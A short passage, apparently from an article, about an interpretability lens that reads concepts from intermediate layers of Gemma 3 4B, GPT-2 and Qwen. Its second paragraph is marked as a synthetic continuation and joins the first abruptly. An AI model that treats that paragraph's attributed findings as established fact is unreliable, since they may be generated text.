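*J-Space* (2026) applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens's top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This result reproduces the readout but doesn't test whether the model uses the concept. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports failing to reproduce the readout on that much older model.

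Qwen's vocabulary includes some Chinese phrases as single tokens. Nanda and his colleagues also found that phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, a result the tests on Claude had not produced. The model normally recognized the pun on "beat" in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example where they suppressed those phrases, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast instead. The result is preliminary, but Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens would miss because no single English token stands for them.
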